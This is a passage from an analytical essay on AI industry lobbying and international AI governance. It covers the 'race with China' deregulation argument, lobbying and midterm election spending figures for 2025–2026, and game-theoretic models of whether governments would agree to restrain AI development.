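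A shared European and American test for AI models before release would be a product standard. Developers on both sides would want an easy test, so moving the decision to transatlantic talks could increase their influence. A limit on training compute is closer to a process standard, since an American laboratory would like a loose limit at home and a tight one in China. But if a treaty sets the same limit for both countries, the laboratory may prefer a loose one, and Chinese laboratories may agree.

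Maggi and Ossa leave out cross-border harm, though they acknowledge that including it would strengthen the case for cooperation. For catastrophic AI risk, this harm is the main reason to negotiate. Even an agreement weakened by lobbyists could therefore be better than no agreement, as in the example where a partial cap raises each country's payoff from 2.5 to 4.75. A weakened agreement would do harm if it replaced stronger national rules, or if governments took it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

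The tariff models also assume that lobbies pursue their members' overall welfare. The owners of AI companies might therefore lobby for caution, since an extinction-level disaster would kill them too. But they may not if they think the risk is low, or if each believes a rival will build the dangerous system anyway.

### The race with China as an argument

Companies can lobby governments with arguments as well as money. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In a March 2025 submission to a US government consultation, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." Google said in its own submission that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. At the Paris AI summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said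 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

This argument can make coming first seem more valuable, restraint seem more dangerous if the rival races, and safety rules seem harmful to national security. If a government accepts it, the government's payoffs may change from those of a stag hunt to those of a prisoner's dilemma, even though it has learned nothing new about the risk of an accident.

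Abiri replies that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if technological leads last, regulation slows innovation, and the extra speed makes a country safer on balance. On the first condition, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If followers catch up that quickly, a head start is worth little and the prisoner's dilemma in RAND's model is less likely. Someone who expects AGI to bring a decisive military advantage would answer that a lead of a few months could be enough.

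The claim that good regulation often speeds up innovation has weaker support. Abiri notes that much of the research concerns environmental rules, and AI companies would be unlikely to spend so much resisting rules they expected to help them. Some rules could still benefit the industry as a whole by reducing uncertainty, even if they cost particular companies money.

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that deregulation harms a country's own security, by making cyberattacks and biological weapons easier and by leaving it with AI systems it cannot control. If that is true whatever the rival does, the game is harmony, not the prisoner's dilemma the title suggests, in which each country gains by deregulating and both end up exposed. Governments then deregulate only because companies and politicians have persuaded them that they are in a different game, and better arguments would be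 enough to change policy. But if deregulating does give a country an advantage over a cautious rival, the countries also need an agreement.

The argument has not always succeeded. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said the United States needed to avoid losing to China, but it never became law. According to NOTUS, attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress that year because members of both parties opposed them. Trump and Bessent still spoke of winning and staying ahead after the Shenzhen summit in 2026, but they may hold that view regardless of lobbying.

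### What the spending shows

More than 500 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. Spending by the main AI companies has kept growing. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each. (A watchdog group puts the total at $7.5 million rather than $5.79 million, because the companies use different accounting methods.)

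The timing fits the idea that regulation provokes lobbying. In June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, and rules for releasing new models became one of the main subjects of lobbying, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). But companies also lobby about data centres, copyright, export controls and government support for the industry, so their spending totals don't measure resistance to safety rules. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company's declaration doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a provision, or whether its spending changed any decision.

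Election spending is much larger and easier to assign to a side. Leading the Future, a network funded by venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology investors, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their results in the November 2026 elections.

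| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million in support |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI regulation law, lost. His opponents' spending may have decided the race, but his supporters spent almost twice as much. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

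The money may even have reduced support for the industry. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation after employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. In an election-day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good.

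Grossman and Helpman's formula gives another reason to doubt that contributions alone explain policy. Buzard reports estimates that the American government values public welfare at least twenty times as much as contributions. Taken literally, these estimates imply that $54 million would buy only policies that cost the public less than $2.7 million, which is trivial next to the possible harm from AI. Trade policy presents the same puzzle, since annual lobbying on trade has cost about $200 million while protection has wasted at least $8 billion a year.

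Part of the answer may be that spending understates influence. In Buzard's model, a lobby that gets acceptable terms in advance has no need to spend. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Infobae. Companies have little reason to fight a voluntary agreement. But the agreement could reflect Trump's own dislike of regulation as easily as the companies' influence.

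Companies also need less influence to stop a law than to pass one. A bill must get through both houses and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman noted after the elections that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. A few friendly senators could therefore be enough to block a treaty, or a bill that most of the public wanted.

Companies sometimes put pressure on the EU by threatening to leave. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might pull out of the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus later met some of industry's demands, though lobbying was probably not the main reason for the delays it introduced.

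### Companies that ask for regulation

Some AI money supports stricter rules, as the midterm figures show, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic declared more lobbying than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, and it has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it goes to elections, as Sledge reports.

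Lobbying for safety can protect an agreement even if it never persuades the industry. In the example where moving w by 0.01 costs $10 million, a $60 million campaign could raise w from 0.5 to 0.56. The companies would then have to spend about $105 million to bring w below 0.455. That is more than the treaty would cost them, so they would not lobby against it.

Critics suspect that companies support regulation for their own benefit. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, reports the accusation that Anthropic promotes policies that would help its business. If a required model test costs $5 million, a developer that earns $100 million loses 5 per cent of its income, while one that earns $10 million loses half. The larger company could gain more than it spent on testing if enough small competitors left the market.

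This charge is most plausible for licences and tests that every developer must pay for. A cap on training compute constrains the largest developers first and lets smaller ones catch up, so it is a poor way to protect a leader. Controls on chip exports, which Amodei also supports, protect American companies from Chinese competitors, but they may also make the Chinese government less willing to accept a cap. One company can therefore lobby both for restraint at home and for policies that may make an international agreement harder to reach.

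A company's claims about risk may be true whatever its motive, but a lobby could also persuade governments that AI is more dangerous than it is. In the RAND example, suppose c is really 1 and both governments believe it is 3. They can then sustain mutual restraint and get 6 each, instead of the 5 they would get from racing with accurate beliefs. The exaggeration helps both countries here, but the table leaves out any harm from going slowly. If restraint delayed medicines or economic growth enough to lower each country's payoff by more than 1 point, the same exaggeration would leave both worse off.
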